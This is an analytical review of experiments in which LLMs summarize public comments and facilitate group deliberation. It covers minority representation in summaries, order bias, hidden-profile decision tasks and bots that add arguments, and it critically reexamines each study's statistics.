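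Suppose 100 people comment on a plan to ban cars from a city centre. 88 support it, and 12 object that disabled residents could no longer reach the clinic. The council will read a summary of five sentences and 120 words. An exactly proportional share for the objectors would be 12% of the summary, which is 0.6 of a sentence or about 14 words. That is enough for "Twelve people objected that disabled residents would be unable to reach the clinic."

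If the summary leaves out the objectors, the council may conclude that nobody objected. It also won't hear about the clinic, so it won't consider an exemption for disabled drivers, which many of the 88 supporters might have accepted. The value of the objection depends little on how many people raised it. Yet the omission would barely lower an average quality score. If the supporters would each give the summary 0.7 out of 1 for reflecting their view and the objectors 0.2, the average is still 0.64.

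### A test of 18 models

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI summaries reflect individual opinions. They asked 3,000 people in the United States to write an opinion on one of ten questions, with 300 people per question. The topics included tipping, tariffs and refugee policy. Eighteen LLMs then summarized sets of 10 to 300 opinions. The prompt gave no instructions about minority views, so the results show what the models do by default.

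Judging every summary from every contributor's standpoint would take far too many human ratings, so Zhu and colleagues trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict a person's ratings from their opinion and the summary. To get training data, they recruited another 4,500 people, who each wrote an opinion on one of the questions, read an AI summary and rated from 1 to 5 how well it reflected their perspective. These participants also rated how informative and neutral the summary was, and whether policymakers should use it. DeliberationJudge gives scores between 0 and 1.

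The 18 models differed little, with averages over the four criteria ranging from 0.550 to 0.622. Scores rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100 and then levelled off.

To test how well AI summaries represent minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. They counted those who said yes as the minority and grouped those who weren't sure with everyone else. Every model represented the minority less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on whether tariffs would have a positive or negative effect, a question where the minority is mainly the smaller of two camps. It was about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives, where a minority view is more likely to be an unusual experience than the less popular side of a debate. Zhu and colleagues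 attribute the difference to the scarcity of minority responses on tariffs, but the type of question could also explain it, and two questions are too few to tell.

One step on the raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 on DeliberationJudge's scale, so the tariff gap was at most about two thirds of a step and the other gap about a sixth. This is a consistent disadvantage, but much less severe than the complete omission in the car-ban example. But the average could still include complete omissions if the summaries left out a few people's views and kept the rest intact. People also misjudge how common their opinions are, so the measured gap would be smaller than the gap for views that really are rare.

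DeliberationJudge is only moderately reliable. Its scores for how well a summary reflects a person's view correlate with human ratings at 0.50, accounting for about a quarter of the variation. General-purpose LLMs do worse, with GPT-5 reaching 0.42 after seeing five rated examples. Their verdicts can also depend on the order in which they see the summaries. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four LLMs chose the better of two summaries, and swapping their order reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts.

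Averaging over 1,000 opinions removes much of DeliberationJudge's random error but none of its bias. If people with minority views rate all summaries harshly, the judge has learned to predict those low ratings, and part of the gap would exist even with a perfectly fair summary. Its scores are also a poor basis for choosing a model. Zhu and colleagues compared its ranking of five models on representation with the human ranking and found a correlation of 0.60, which two random rankings of five items would reach about one time in six. Its rank correlation with individual human ratings of representation fell from 0.47 to 0.20 on two topics outside its training. This drop matters less for the minority test, because both of the test's questions were among the ten training topics.

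### Does the order of comments matter?

The abstract of Zhu and colleagues' paper mentions bias from input order as a risk, but their test in the revised version found no such effect. Ma (2025) found one with longer texts in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized 40 sets of three news articles on abortion (one supporting abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed) in all six possible orders. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the summary was closer to whichever article came first, but the differences were small (between 0.02 and 0.04). Measures of shared wording and factual consistency showed no reliable effect.

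Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, found a larger effect in 50 European Parliament debates. Five LLMs summarized the debates. Another LLM then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the reconstruction with the original speech. This method penalizes a summary that credits a speaker with an opponent's position, an error that standard measures barely penalize. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, completely omitted many speakers from the middle of a debate. Two Claude models favoured early speakers. GPT-5 showed little bias by speaking order, so the bias isn't inevitable in LLMs.

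Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no effect on the order bias, but summarizing in stages reduced it. In the most effective version, the LLM first briefly lists the issues, positions, arguments and proposals in each speech. It then summarizes each category across all speeches and writes the final text from those summaries. For Claude Sonnet 4, the regression results imply that the score of a speaker in the middle of a debate rises from 0.17 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first speaker's score falls from 0.46 to 0.38, so the gap narrows partly because speakers favoured by the simple method score lower.

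With the order bias reduced, Cunningham and colleagues could see that Phi-4 covered left-of-centre parties more fully than other parties. The Claude models had a similar tilt. This tilt matters more for homogenization than the order effect does. Organizers can shuffle the comments so that no viewpoint always comes first, but a political tilt would skew every summary by the same model in the same direction, so summaries of separate consultations could look more alike than the participants' views were.

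### Canada's critics

Mahajan examined the official Canadian summaries on education and on trust in AI, using 5,253 responses. Each response received a coverage score, which measures how close it is in meaning to the most similar of the six summary sentences, according to a text encoder. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, the summaries scored 9.1% and 8.0% lower than six randomly drawn responses. That comparison favored the responses, because each one combined answers to as many as three sub-questions and could be much longer than a sentence. The revised version used random text of exactly the same length as the summaries. The summaries then scored higher, although whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the encoder.

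The first version also describes 16.9% and 15.3% of participants as effectively excluded. These percentages mean little because Mahajan counted people as excluded if they scored more than one standard deviation below the average. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of people fall below that line, however good the summary is.

The main finding, about which responses scored low, held after the revision. In the April figures, 88.1% of the 193 responses expressing distrust of technology and its oversight scored below the threshold, as did 78.6% of the 173 criticizing educational technology. None of the 335 responses about workforce skills scored below it.

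Dissent doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. Only 0.7% of a group sceptical of AI in education fell below the line, compared with 50.2% of a group that wanted transparency and regulation, which isn't a fringe demand. The encoder probably responds to topic and vocabulary as well as opinion. A critic who uses the government's terms could therefore score well even if the summary contradicts the criticism.

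### Would people do better?

Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Cunningham and colleagues compared the models with human summarizers, so their results don't show that AI does worse than people. Direct comparisons are rare. In early 2024, Australia's financial regulator tested Llama2-70B on public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) reports that the model's summaries scored lower than human ones on all criteria. The reviewers didn't know that AI was involved, and according to Riotact (2024) they scored the human summaries about twice as high. But Llama 2 is several generations old, and it was told to focus on references to the regulator, so the trial reveals little about minority opinions.

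*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) did measure representation, and found that two automated methods of producing questions generally represented participants better than a human moderator's choice. The study used past deliberations in which participants proposed questions for a panel of experts and a moderator chose the few that time allowed. In one method, an LLM wrote questions that synthesized the proposals. In the other, an optimization program picked a set from the originals. Neither method consistently beat the other. The measure was indirect, because De and colleagues inferred how much people would value a question from its similarity to the one they had proposed. A moderator may also have had good reasons to choose a question that few people had thought of.

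### What readers take from a summary

Few experiments have tested how these summaries affect their readers. Researchers could test this directly by showing some people a summary that includes the dissent and others the same summary without it, then measuring their opinions on the issue. None of the studies discussed here did this.

The closest evidence comes from web search. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,004 people viewed mock results pages on publicly debated issues. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes and policy support closer to its stance than those who saw none. This makes it plausible that a slanted summary of a consultation would also sway readers, but people may react differently to a summary of what other citizens think than to a summary of information about an issue.

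*Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) tested summaries of real public comments, but measured people's views of local government instead of their opinions on the issues. Its tool, VoicesView, retrieves what residents said at council meetings and summarizes it with citations to the original comments. Among 72 people in Ann Arbor and Seattle, the share who agreed that their voice is heard in local government rose from 28% to 46% after they used the tool. Their belief that public comments influence the council's decisions did not increase. A sense of being heard is therefore weak evidence that a summary is fair, especially among readers who don't know what it left out.

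### Quotas, links and critiques

A quota could guarantee dissenters a place in the summary. De and colleagues use a rule from voting theory called justified representation. If a summary has k sentences for n people, any group of at least n/k people with shared preferences should have at least one sentence that represents them. In the car-ban example, n/k is 100/5, or 20, so a summary can satisfy the rule and still omit the 12 objectors. The rule would guarantee them a sentence only if the summary had at least nine, which would lower the threshold to 11.1. De and colleagues' audit also calculates how small a group the guarantee covers, so organizers could set a stricter standard and check whether a text meets it.

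*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) applied justified representation to the ranking of online comments about campus protests. This improved representation without harming other measures of conversational quality. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) notes that when seven opinions are to be chosen, two very popular ones may be enough to satisfy justified representation, leaving the other five places unconstrained. Both papers select people's own comments, so an LLM doesn't soften them. A quota for sentences in a written summary would be harder to enforce, because someone would have to decide whether a vague sentence represents the objectors.

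Links to source comments, like those in VoicesView, let readers check whether a sentence is faithful to what people said, but readers can't use them to find comments that no sentence cites. Organizers could publish a list of uncited comments alongside the summary, which would at least show critics where to look for missing views.

The people being summarized are best placed to notice what a summary leaves out. In the Habermas Machine, participants' critiques gave minority opinions more weight, but only in small groups. With thousands of participants, an LLM would have to summarize the critiques too, and it could omit the same people's views again.

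## Do groups with an AI facilitator reach the right answer more often?

During a discussion, an AI facilitator can list the facts shared so far or ask a silent member to speak, which may bring out information the group would otherwise have missed. Two large randomized experiments have tested whether this leads to better decisions, using the same kind of puzzle with a correct answer. In one, groups with an AI facilitator shared more facts but did not make better decisions. In the other, the share of groups that agreed on the right answer rose from 32.6% to 56.5%.

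### How a group can know the answer and miss it

The puzzle is a hidden-profile task, in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example in which three judges compare two candidates, A and B. A has six strengths and three weaknesses, while B has three strengths and six weaknesses, so A is better. All three judges know A's weaknesses and B's strengths. Each also knows two of A's strengths and two of B's weaknesses that the others don't.

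| Facts known to | A's strengths | A's weaknesses | B's strengths | B's weaknesses | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | B |
| Judge 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | B |
| Judge 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | B |
| All three together | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | A |

All three judges start out wrongly preferring B, so taking a vote or averaging their scores would pick B. The group can find A only by exchanging facts.

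Groups usually miss the best option when the facts form a hidden profile, meaning that members must combine what they each know to identify it. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) recounts an experiment that Garold Stasser and William Titus published in 1985. In it, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when the profile was hidden. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies in which groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the profile was hidden.

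Shared facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each of three members has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all three know then comes up 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), compared with 40% for a fact that only one knows. The three-person groups that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied raised 79% of the shared facts and 55% of the unshared ones. A member's silence is especially harmful in this task because nobody else can supply the facts that only that member knows.

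Early favourites add to the difficulty because people repeat facts that support their preferred option more often than facts that count against it. Some groups compare preferences instead of facts, and one group in the experiment chose a candidate without mentioning a fact about any of the candidates. Even sharing all the facts may not be enough. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave people their own share of the facts and then a written discussion that contained all the facts, but people still hardly ever found the best option.

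A group's chance of finding the right answer depends heavily on whether its members start with the same favourite. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had students choose a pilot from four candidates, and formed 135 groups according to whom each student preferred beforehand. When all three members began with the same wrong favourite, 2 of 28 groups (7%) found the best candidate. When they disagreed but were all wrong, 12 of 46 groups (26%) did. When they disagreed and one of them already favoured the best candidate, 26 of 42 (62%) did. All 19 groups with full information found the best candidate. Disagreement also made discussions longer, at 26 minutes on average compared with 15 in groups that began in agreement.

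### More facts, but no better decisions

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,475 people for 281 groups with five decision makers each. Each group had ten minutes in a text chat to choose one of three fictional cities, Eldoron, Myloria or Cragnio, to host an event like the Olympics. There were ten facts about each city, such as its humid weather or friendly residents, and each member saw 14 or 15 of the 30. If each favourable fact adds a point and each unfavourable fact subtracts one, the full set gives Eldoron 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0, which makes Eldoron the right choice. But on the facts that any one member saw, Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2, so all five members began with facts that favoured the wrong city.

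Alsobay and colleagues randomly assigned the groups to four conditions. Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message at the start asking everyone to share what they knew. Others had a human facilitator, a sixth participant who had no facts about the cities. The rest had GPT-4o, an LLM from OpenAI, as facilitator. It received the transcript every 90 seconds and whenever a member addressed it, and it replied to the whole group. The human and AI facilitators had the same instructions, which were to make sure everyone was heard and to keep a scoreboard of pros and cons.

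Groups with the AI raised 2.9 more facts on average than groups without help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. The gain probably came from members who would otherwise have contributed nothing. Every member added at least one new fact in 61% of the AI-facilitated groups, compared with 47% of those with a human facilitator and 39% of those without help. The AI addressed a member directly in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators. Human facilitators may have found it awkward to call on strangers.

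The groups' decisions did not improve. Eldoron was the choice of 31% of groups without help, 21% of those that saw the message, 30% of those with a human facilitator and 23% of those with the AI. These differences could be due to chance. Between the groups with the AI (16 of 70) and those without help (22 of 70), the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 6. The experiment could therefore have missed a small improvement, but a large one is very unlikely for this task and this facilitator.

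Alsobay and colleagues also calculated which city each group should have chosen based on the facts it raised. The answer was Eldoron for 60% of groups without help and 63% of groups with the AI, so the additional facts hardly changed which city was ahead. At least 28 of the 70 AI-facilitated groups raised facts that favoured Eldoron overall but still chose another city.

Facts in favor of Myloria seem to have carried more weight. In a statistical model of the groups' choices, each extra fact in favor of Eldoron multiplied the odds of choosing it over Myloria by about 1.5, while each extra fact in favor of Myloria roughly halved them. A group that raised one more of each would therefore have been less likely to choose Eldoron. This is a correlation, and other differences between groups could contribute to it. But it fits the older finding that people discount facts that go against their first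 preference, a bias that a facilitator can't correct just by asking for more facts.

These decisions may not have been wrong, though, because participants never learned the scoring rule, and someone who cares more about nightlife than public transport could reasonably prefer Myloria. Alsobay and colleagues treat the score as a benchmark for diagnosing where groups fail, not as a standard every sensible group must meet. Their experiment had no groups with all the facts, so we don't know how many such groups would have chosen Eldoron.

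### Summaries, nudges and challenges on demand

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose one of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching and publications. All three members saw the ratings for four attributes, and each member also saw the ratings for two that the others did not see. The researchers told participants that the right candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. Candidate A had four, and B and C had three each.

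The facilitator was GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model. It could not see the ratings, only what members wrote about them. The system checked the chat every ten seconds for new messages. When it found one, the model scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful they would be at that moment:

- a summary, for when members were discussing several things at once or repeating themselves;
- a nudge, for when someone had gone quiet or had spoken only in general terms;
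- a devil's advocate message, which argued for another candidate when members agreed quickly without objections.

If the highest score was above 70, the model wrote a message of fewer than 75 words. If a member wrote something in the meantime, the system discarded the message and started again with the new transcript. The instructions also lowered an intervention's score if the AI had recently used it.

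In 46 groups, each member had an AI facilitator whose messages nobody else saw. In another 46, the members shared a public one, and the remaining 46 groups had none. All three members chose A in 15 of the groups without a facilitator, and in 26 in each of the other conditions. The gain for the two AI conditions combined is 24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 41. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

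Córdova and colleagues also excluded 48 groups under rules they had set in advance, mostly because someone did not cast a final vote. They do not report how many exclusions came from each condition. If the AI affected who stayed to the end, the remaining groups may not be fully comparable across conditions. Alsobay and colleagues excluded 36 of 317 groups, and report that 15 came from the condition with human facilitators and seven from each of the others.

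### More accurate, or just more united?

A group in the hiring task counted as correct only if all three members voted for candidate A. It could fail by agreeing on the wrong candidate or by splitting its vote, so an AI could raise the score simply by getting members to agree. The pay also encouraged agreement, because members earned a $1.50 bonus only if all three voted for the right candidate. Once two had settled on someone, the third could earn the bonus only by joining them, even with serious doubts.

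Unanimity did rise sharply. Córdova and colleagues do not report how often unanimous groups were wrong, but their other figures are enough to calculate it. Relative to no facilitator, the odds ratios for unanimity were 4.11 with the private AI and 4.75 with the public one. With 46 groups in each condition, these ratios imply 23 unanimous groups without a facilitator, 37 with the private AI and 38 with the public AI. (The odds are 23/23 = 1, 37/9 = 4.11 and 38/8 = 4.75.) Subtracting the correct groups from these totals gives the number that agreed on the wrong candidate.

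| | No facilitator | Private AI | Public AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were wrong | 35% | 30% | 32% |

In every condition, about a third of unanimous groups were wrong. The AI made agreement much more common, but not noticeably more or less reliable. The number of correct groups rose by 11, which counts against the most sceptical reading of the result, that the AI pushed split groups to agree on a candidate at random. If it had, only about 5 of the 14 or 15 additional unanimous groups would have been right.

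But mistakes became harder to spot with an AI facilitator. Of the 31 groups that failed without a facilitator, 8 failed unanimously, compared with 23 of the 40 that failed with an AI. A unanimous vote for the wrong candidate removes the warning that disagreement gives, as convergence did in the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues. The rise in unanimous errors from 8 groups to 11 or 12 could easily be chance, but the fall in split votes is far too large to be.

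Córdova and colleagues did not report how many groups had a majority for A, which makes the results harder to interpret. Without a facilitator, any number of the 23 split groups could have had two votes for A, so majority accuracy could be anywhere from 33% to 83%. The range is 57% to 76% with the private AI and 57% to 74% with the public one. If half of the split groups in every condition had a majority for A, the AI's advantage would shrink from 24 points to about 8. If about three quarters did, it would disappear. The missing count matters less where a decision must be unanimous, as in many juries, because reaching agreement is then part of the task. A hiring committee that decides by majority might gain much less from the same facilitator.

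Some groups chose A even though most of their members had no factual reason to prefer A to both rivals. Córdova and colleagues used the transcripts to count the members for whom A was clearly ahead on the facts they had seen or heard by the end. In 28 groups without a facilitator, there was at most one such member, yet 6 of these groups (21%) voted unanimously for A. Among groups with at most one such member, 15 of 33 with the private AI (45%) and 10 of 23 with the public AI (43%) did the same. The other members may have followed a colleague who had reason to prefer A, or guessed well between candidates who looked about equal.

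Such groups account for nine of the eleven additional correct decisions with the private AI, but only four of the eleven with the public AI. Better pooling of information therefore explains the public AI's result more convincingly than the private AI's. However, the subgroups are small, and the researchers could form them only after the discussions, so they can't establish what caused the gain.

### Why the two experiments may differ

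Members' starting favourites are probably a large part of the explanation. In the city task, all five members of a group had facts that favoured Myloria. In the hiring task, one member's facts favoured A, another's B and the third's C, so someone had reason to argue for the right candidate from the start. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups chose correctly 7% of the time when everyone began with the same wrong favourite, and 62% of the time when members disagreed and one of them was right.

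In an older experiment even closer to the hiring task, groups of three also chose among three candidates for a professorship (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2001, *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*). According to Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups whose members all preferred different candidates were right 50% of the time, and groups whose members agreed at the start were never right. The 50% is close to the 56.5% that Córdova and colleagues found with an AI. Córdova's groups without a facilitator may have done worse because they were strangers typing to each other, typically for less than eight minutes. If so, the AI may have partly made up for a hurried discussion. The comparison is loose, because the participants and procedures differed.

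The hiring task was also easier to finish once members began sharing. If each member reveals only the exceptional ratings that support their own favourite, all three candidates have three exceptional ratings. A's exceptional rating for collaborations breaks the tie, but only the member whose facts favour C knows it. A facilitator can bring it out by asking that member one question about collaborations. Córdova and colleagues made this easier by giving the facilitator the names of the attributes that each member held. The facilitator in the city task had no such list, and neither would most facilitators of real meetings.

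The hiring groups also had a scoring rule. Members knew that they had to count exceptional ratings, and the AI's summaries listed how many each candidate had so far. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* found that individuals were more likely to detect the best option when they listed and organized all the information, so a running count could plausibly help a group too. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* starts from the related idea that groups may overlook fewer unshared facts if they believe the task has a demonstrably correct answer. The AI in the city task also kept a tally, but its groups had no agreed way to turn pros and cons into a decision.

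Clear ratings and pay are not enough by themselves to lead groups to the right answer. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes gave groups rated attributes and paid them for choosing the best option, but the groups did worse than random guessing. The ratings had made members' initial preferences more alike, which again suggests that the main obstacle is members favouring the same wrong option from the start.

The two experiments also measured success differently. Alsobay and colleagues took the majority's reported choice as the group's decision, and members were unanimous in 254 of their 281 groups. An AI that mainly helps groups reach unanimity would have had little to add. This could explain much of the gap between the results even if the two facilitators worked equally well.

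Córdova and colleagues credit their design, which combined three kinds of intervention and sent them when the model judged they would help. They may be right, since GPT-4o's messages in the city task arrived on a schedule and averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for human facilitators, and some participants complained of repetition and of feeling rushed. Devil's advocate messages could also have helped by reopening decisions that groups had made too early. But the hiring task also had smaller groups and a newer model, and neither team varied any of these features alone. A useful next experiment would use one facilitator and one task, and vary only whether members start with the same wrong favourite.

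### Private or public messages

The private and public facilitators each led to 26 correct decisions out of 46. With so few groups, the true difference could be as large as 20 percentage points in either direction, so this result doesn't show that they work equally well.

The public and private AI facilitators seem to have affected the discussions differently. Groups with the public AI revealed an average of 2.3 of the six privately held ratings for the right candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. Groups with the private AI revealed 1.9, which was not reliably more than 1.7. But they repeated facts that everyone already knew about half as often as groups without a facilitator did. Groups with either AI wrote nearly 60% more messages agreeing with a choice. The public AI also led to 54% more messages about how to decide, such as "so who shall we choose?"

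A public message can help members coordinate even when it is meant to make them question their consensus. The model was instructed to begin devil's advocate messages by stating the current consensus, so a message arguing for B might first remind everyone that the group was leaning toward A. Córdova and colleagues did not test whether this contributed to the rise in unanimity. They also do not report how often the summaries were accurate. A wrong count in a public summary would mislead all three members at once, and three private facilitators all running on GPT-5 might each make the same mistake.

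Participants rated the public AI higher than the private one on all eight questions about its usefulness, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. The largest difference, about half a point on a five-point scale, was in how much participants felt they were collaborating with the facilitator. One member with a private facilitator wished that "the messages were universal info between all participants".

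Earlier work, by contrast, favored private messages. Do, Kong and colleagues, in *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?*, compared five ways for a chat agent to encourage members who contribute little. Córdova and colleagues cite their finding that private nudges were more effective than public ones, and *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) adds that people received the private nudges better. The results may conflict because nudges and summaries serve different purposes. A summary is most useful when everyone sees the same one, while a public nudge can embarrass the person it names. A participant in the city task said the AI's attention felt "like it singled me out". Combining private nudges with public summaries might therefore work better than using either format alone, though neither experiment tried this.

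Some platforms already send nudges privately. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a system that prompts a participant who has not spoken for a set time, typically three minutes, and prompts everyone after 20 seconds of silence. The message can include the least-discussed argument on the current topic, so it may influence what people say as well as whether they speak. The system skips some nudges at random so its designers can compare what people do with and without a nudge. Randomly skipping summaries, nudges or challenges in the hiring task could similarly show which of them produced the gain.

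## Can an AI bring more arguments and dissent into a discussion?

The facilitators in the hidden-profile experiments mostly drew out what members already knew. Other systems add something the group lacks, such as an argument nobody has made, a question about the other side's reasons or an objection to the emerging consensus. Researchers have tested these systems mainly on questions of value, where like-minded people may never hear the case against their view.

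Viewpoint diversity covers both the range of arguments people hear and the range of positions they hold, and one can grow while the other shrinks. Suppose three of five committee members support a car ban and two oppose it. An AI raises six new arguments, and some of them persuade the two opponents to support the ban. The committee has heard more arguments than it would have without the AI, but all five members now hold the same position.

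### A bot that posts missing arguments

In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) tested ArgumentBot in two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of four or five had ten minutes in a chatroom to discuss whether health care should use AI.

The researchers first surveyed 66 experts from politics, academia and civil society and drew nearly 40 arguments from their answers, such as that AI can spot rare symptoms or cost jobs. After two, five and eight minutes of discussion, an LLM compared the chat with this list and randomly picked an argument nobody had made. The bot posted it as a question beginning "Have you considered", with a one-sentence explanation, and didn't ask anyone to respond.

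The researchers used GPT-4o to count how many of the listed arguments appeared in the participants' own comments, excluding the bot's. Two of the researchers checked 100 comments and agreed with GPT-4o's classifications in 80% of cases. The table shows the average number of distinct arguments per group. The bot was always called Alex, but its label varied.

| Label | First experiment | Second experiment |
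|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Alex | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | not tested | 16.4 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | not tested | 16.6 |

Groups with the bot made between 0.8 and 2 more arguments than groups without it. Since the bot posted up to three arguments, members could have produced the whole gain by repeating or answering them. Vuk and colleagues also suggest that the bot's messages may have prompted new ideas, but they don't separate the two explanations. They could do so by checking how many of the additional arguments the bot had just posted. The count also excludes any argument that isn't on the experts' list.

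Telling people that the moderator was an AI did not remove the effect. The number of arguments per person rose by 0.15 standard deviations with the moderator labeled as an AI and by 0.23 with the moderator without that label. This difference could be due to chance, so disclosure may have made no difference or may have weakened the bot's effect somewhat. The bot's role seems to have mattered more. When it appeared as an ordinary participant in the second experiment, it did not reliably change the number of arguments per person, with or without the AI label. But the platform highlighted only the moderators' messages in orange, so people may just have noticed them more.

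Vuk and colleagues report that the bot did not change how balanced participation was, but their measure could hardly have shown a change. They divided each person's number of comments by the group's average and compared these ratios across conditions. If four people write five comments each, every ratio is 1. If one person writes 17 and the others write one each, the ratios are 3.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which also average 1. Only the spread of the ratios would show whether someone dominated. Participants' ratings give some reason for concern. In the second experiment, people in all four bot conditions were less likely to feel that everyone had an equal opportunity to contribute, although there was no such drop in the first experiment.

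Participants reported encountering more arguments they hadn't considered, but they didn't rate the range of viewpoints as wider, and in the second experiment they rated the discussion as less representative. An argument from a list may not feel like a viewpoint if nobody in the discussion holds it. The bot also chose its arguments without regard to what people were talking about. In one chat, just after a participant said that AI was unreliable and would eliminate jobs, the bot brought up the difficulty of integrating AI into existing health systems, and the others went on discussing jobs and efficiency.

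A fixed list gives each group arguments it would have missed, but it could also make separate discussions more alike because every group hears arguments from the same list. Vuk and colleagues acknowledge that the list contains expert and mainstream ideas and no fringe opinions.

### Seven minutes of questions before the discussion

An AI can also guide members' reflection before they meet. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested this with 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring Medicaid recipients to work, or letting the police use live facial recognition in public.

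Everyone read a short neutral briefing, then spent seven minutes on one of three activities. In 128 groups, each member talked privately with a chatbot. In 132 groups, members were asked to write alone about what their view was and why, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how someone with a different view might argue. Members of the other 131 groups watched an unrelated video. All the groups then had ten minutes to discuss the policy in a text chat without AI.

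The chatbot ran on Gemma 4, an open model from Google. Its instructions were to stay neutral, keep its replies to two or three sentences and not try to change anyone's mind. It covered the same three questions, often by asking how the policy would work in practice. It could also introduce a competing consideration, so it supplied some arguments too. For example, it told an opponent of facial recognition that supporters might think identifying suspects quickly is worth the loss of privacy. In the group discussion, this participant said the technology could help find criminals and missing people, but still opposed it.

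Li and colleagues judged the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues published in 2003 to score political debate. The index draws on Habermas's account of how people should argue, and its scores don't depend on which side someone takes. The version for this experiment rates every message on seven scales.

| Scale | Range | What earns the top score |
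|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0–1 | Responding to someone else's point |
| Level of justification | 0–3 | Giving at least two complete explanations of why a reason supports a demand |
| Content of justification | 0–2 | Appealing to the common good, including the interests of the worst off |
| Respect for groups | 0–2 | Saying something positive about the people a policy affects |
| Respect for demands | 0–2 | Saying something positive about another person's proposal |
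| Respect for counterarguments | 0–3 | Acknowledging an opposing argument and granting its value |
| Constructive politics | 0–2 | Seeking common ground or a compromise on the policy itself |

A message's score is the sum of the seven. Even a message that says only "I'm against it" gets about 3 points, because a neutral message gets one point for content and one for each of the first two kinds of respect. A group's score is the average over all its messages about the policy.

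Groups whose members had talked with the chatbot scored 0.23 points higher than groups that had watched the video, or roughly one extra point for every four messages. The gap was 0.31 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The chatbot groups also scored 0.19 points higher than groups whose members had written alone (d = 0.27), which did no better than the video groups. The writers had the same three questions, so the questions alone can't explain the gain. The back-and-forth with the chatbot may have helped, or the considerations it added.

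A group can score well on this index and still be badly informed. The index also doesn't count how many different arguments came up, so this result is about how well people argued, while ArgumentBot's was about the range of arguments they raised.

The same Gemma model that ran the chatbot also scored the discussions. The discussions contained only human messages, but people who had just spent seven minutes with the chatbot may have picked up its phrasing or its tendency to concede points, and the model may give higher scores to messages that sound like its own. To check the scores, Li and colleagues had a different Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rescore every message, and its group scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.88. They also had human raters score a sample of 108 messages. The raters' total scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.70, but their scores for respect for groups correlated at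 only 0.05.

These checks make it unlikely that Gemma's scores are arbitrary, but they don't rule out a small bias in favour of the chatbot groups, and a small bias matters when the difference is 0.23 points. Li and colleagues don't report whether the effect remains when Gemini's scores replace Gemma's, and Gemini might have the same bias. A better check would be a larger sample of human ratings from each condition, by raters who don't know which groups used the chatbot.

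The gain appeared mainly where members disagreed. In the 303 groups with at least one supporter and one opponent of the policy, the chatbot groups scored 0.27 points above the video groups (d = 0.38). In the 88 one-sided groups, the difference was 0.03. The evidence that the two effects differ is weak, although it makes sense that thinking about an opponent's reasons helps most when an opponent is present. The published confidence intervals imply that the 0.24-point gap could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. About three quarters of the one-sided groups discussed public broadcasting, so the topic could explain part of the gap.

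### More perspectives, fewer positions

People's positions still moved closer together when their arguments were better. Li and colleagues measured the distance between the two most extreme opinions in each group, on a seven-point scale, just before and just after the discussion. It shrank by 0.37 points in the video groups, 0.45 in the writing groups and 0.56 in the chatbot groups. They conclude that opinions converged most after the chatbot and suggest that the chatbot may prepare people to reach a deeper consensus.

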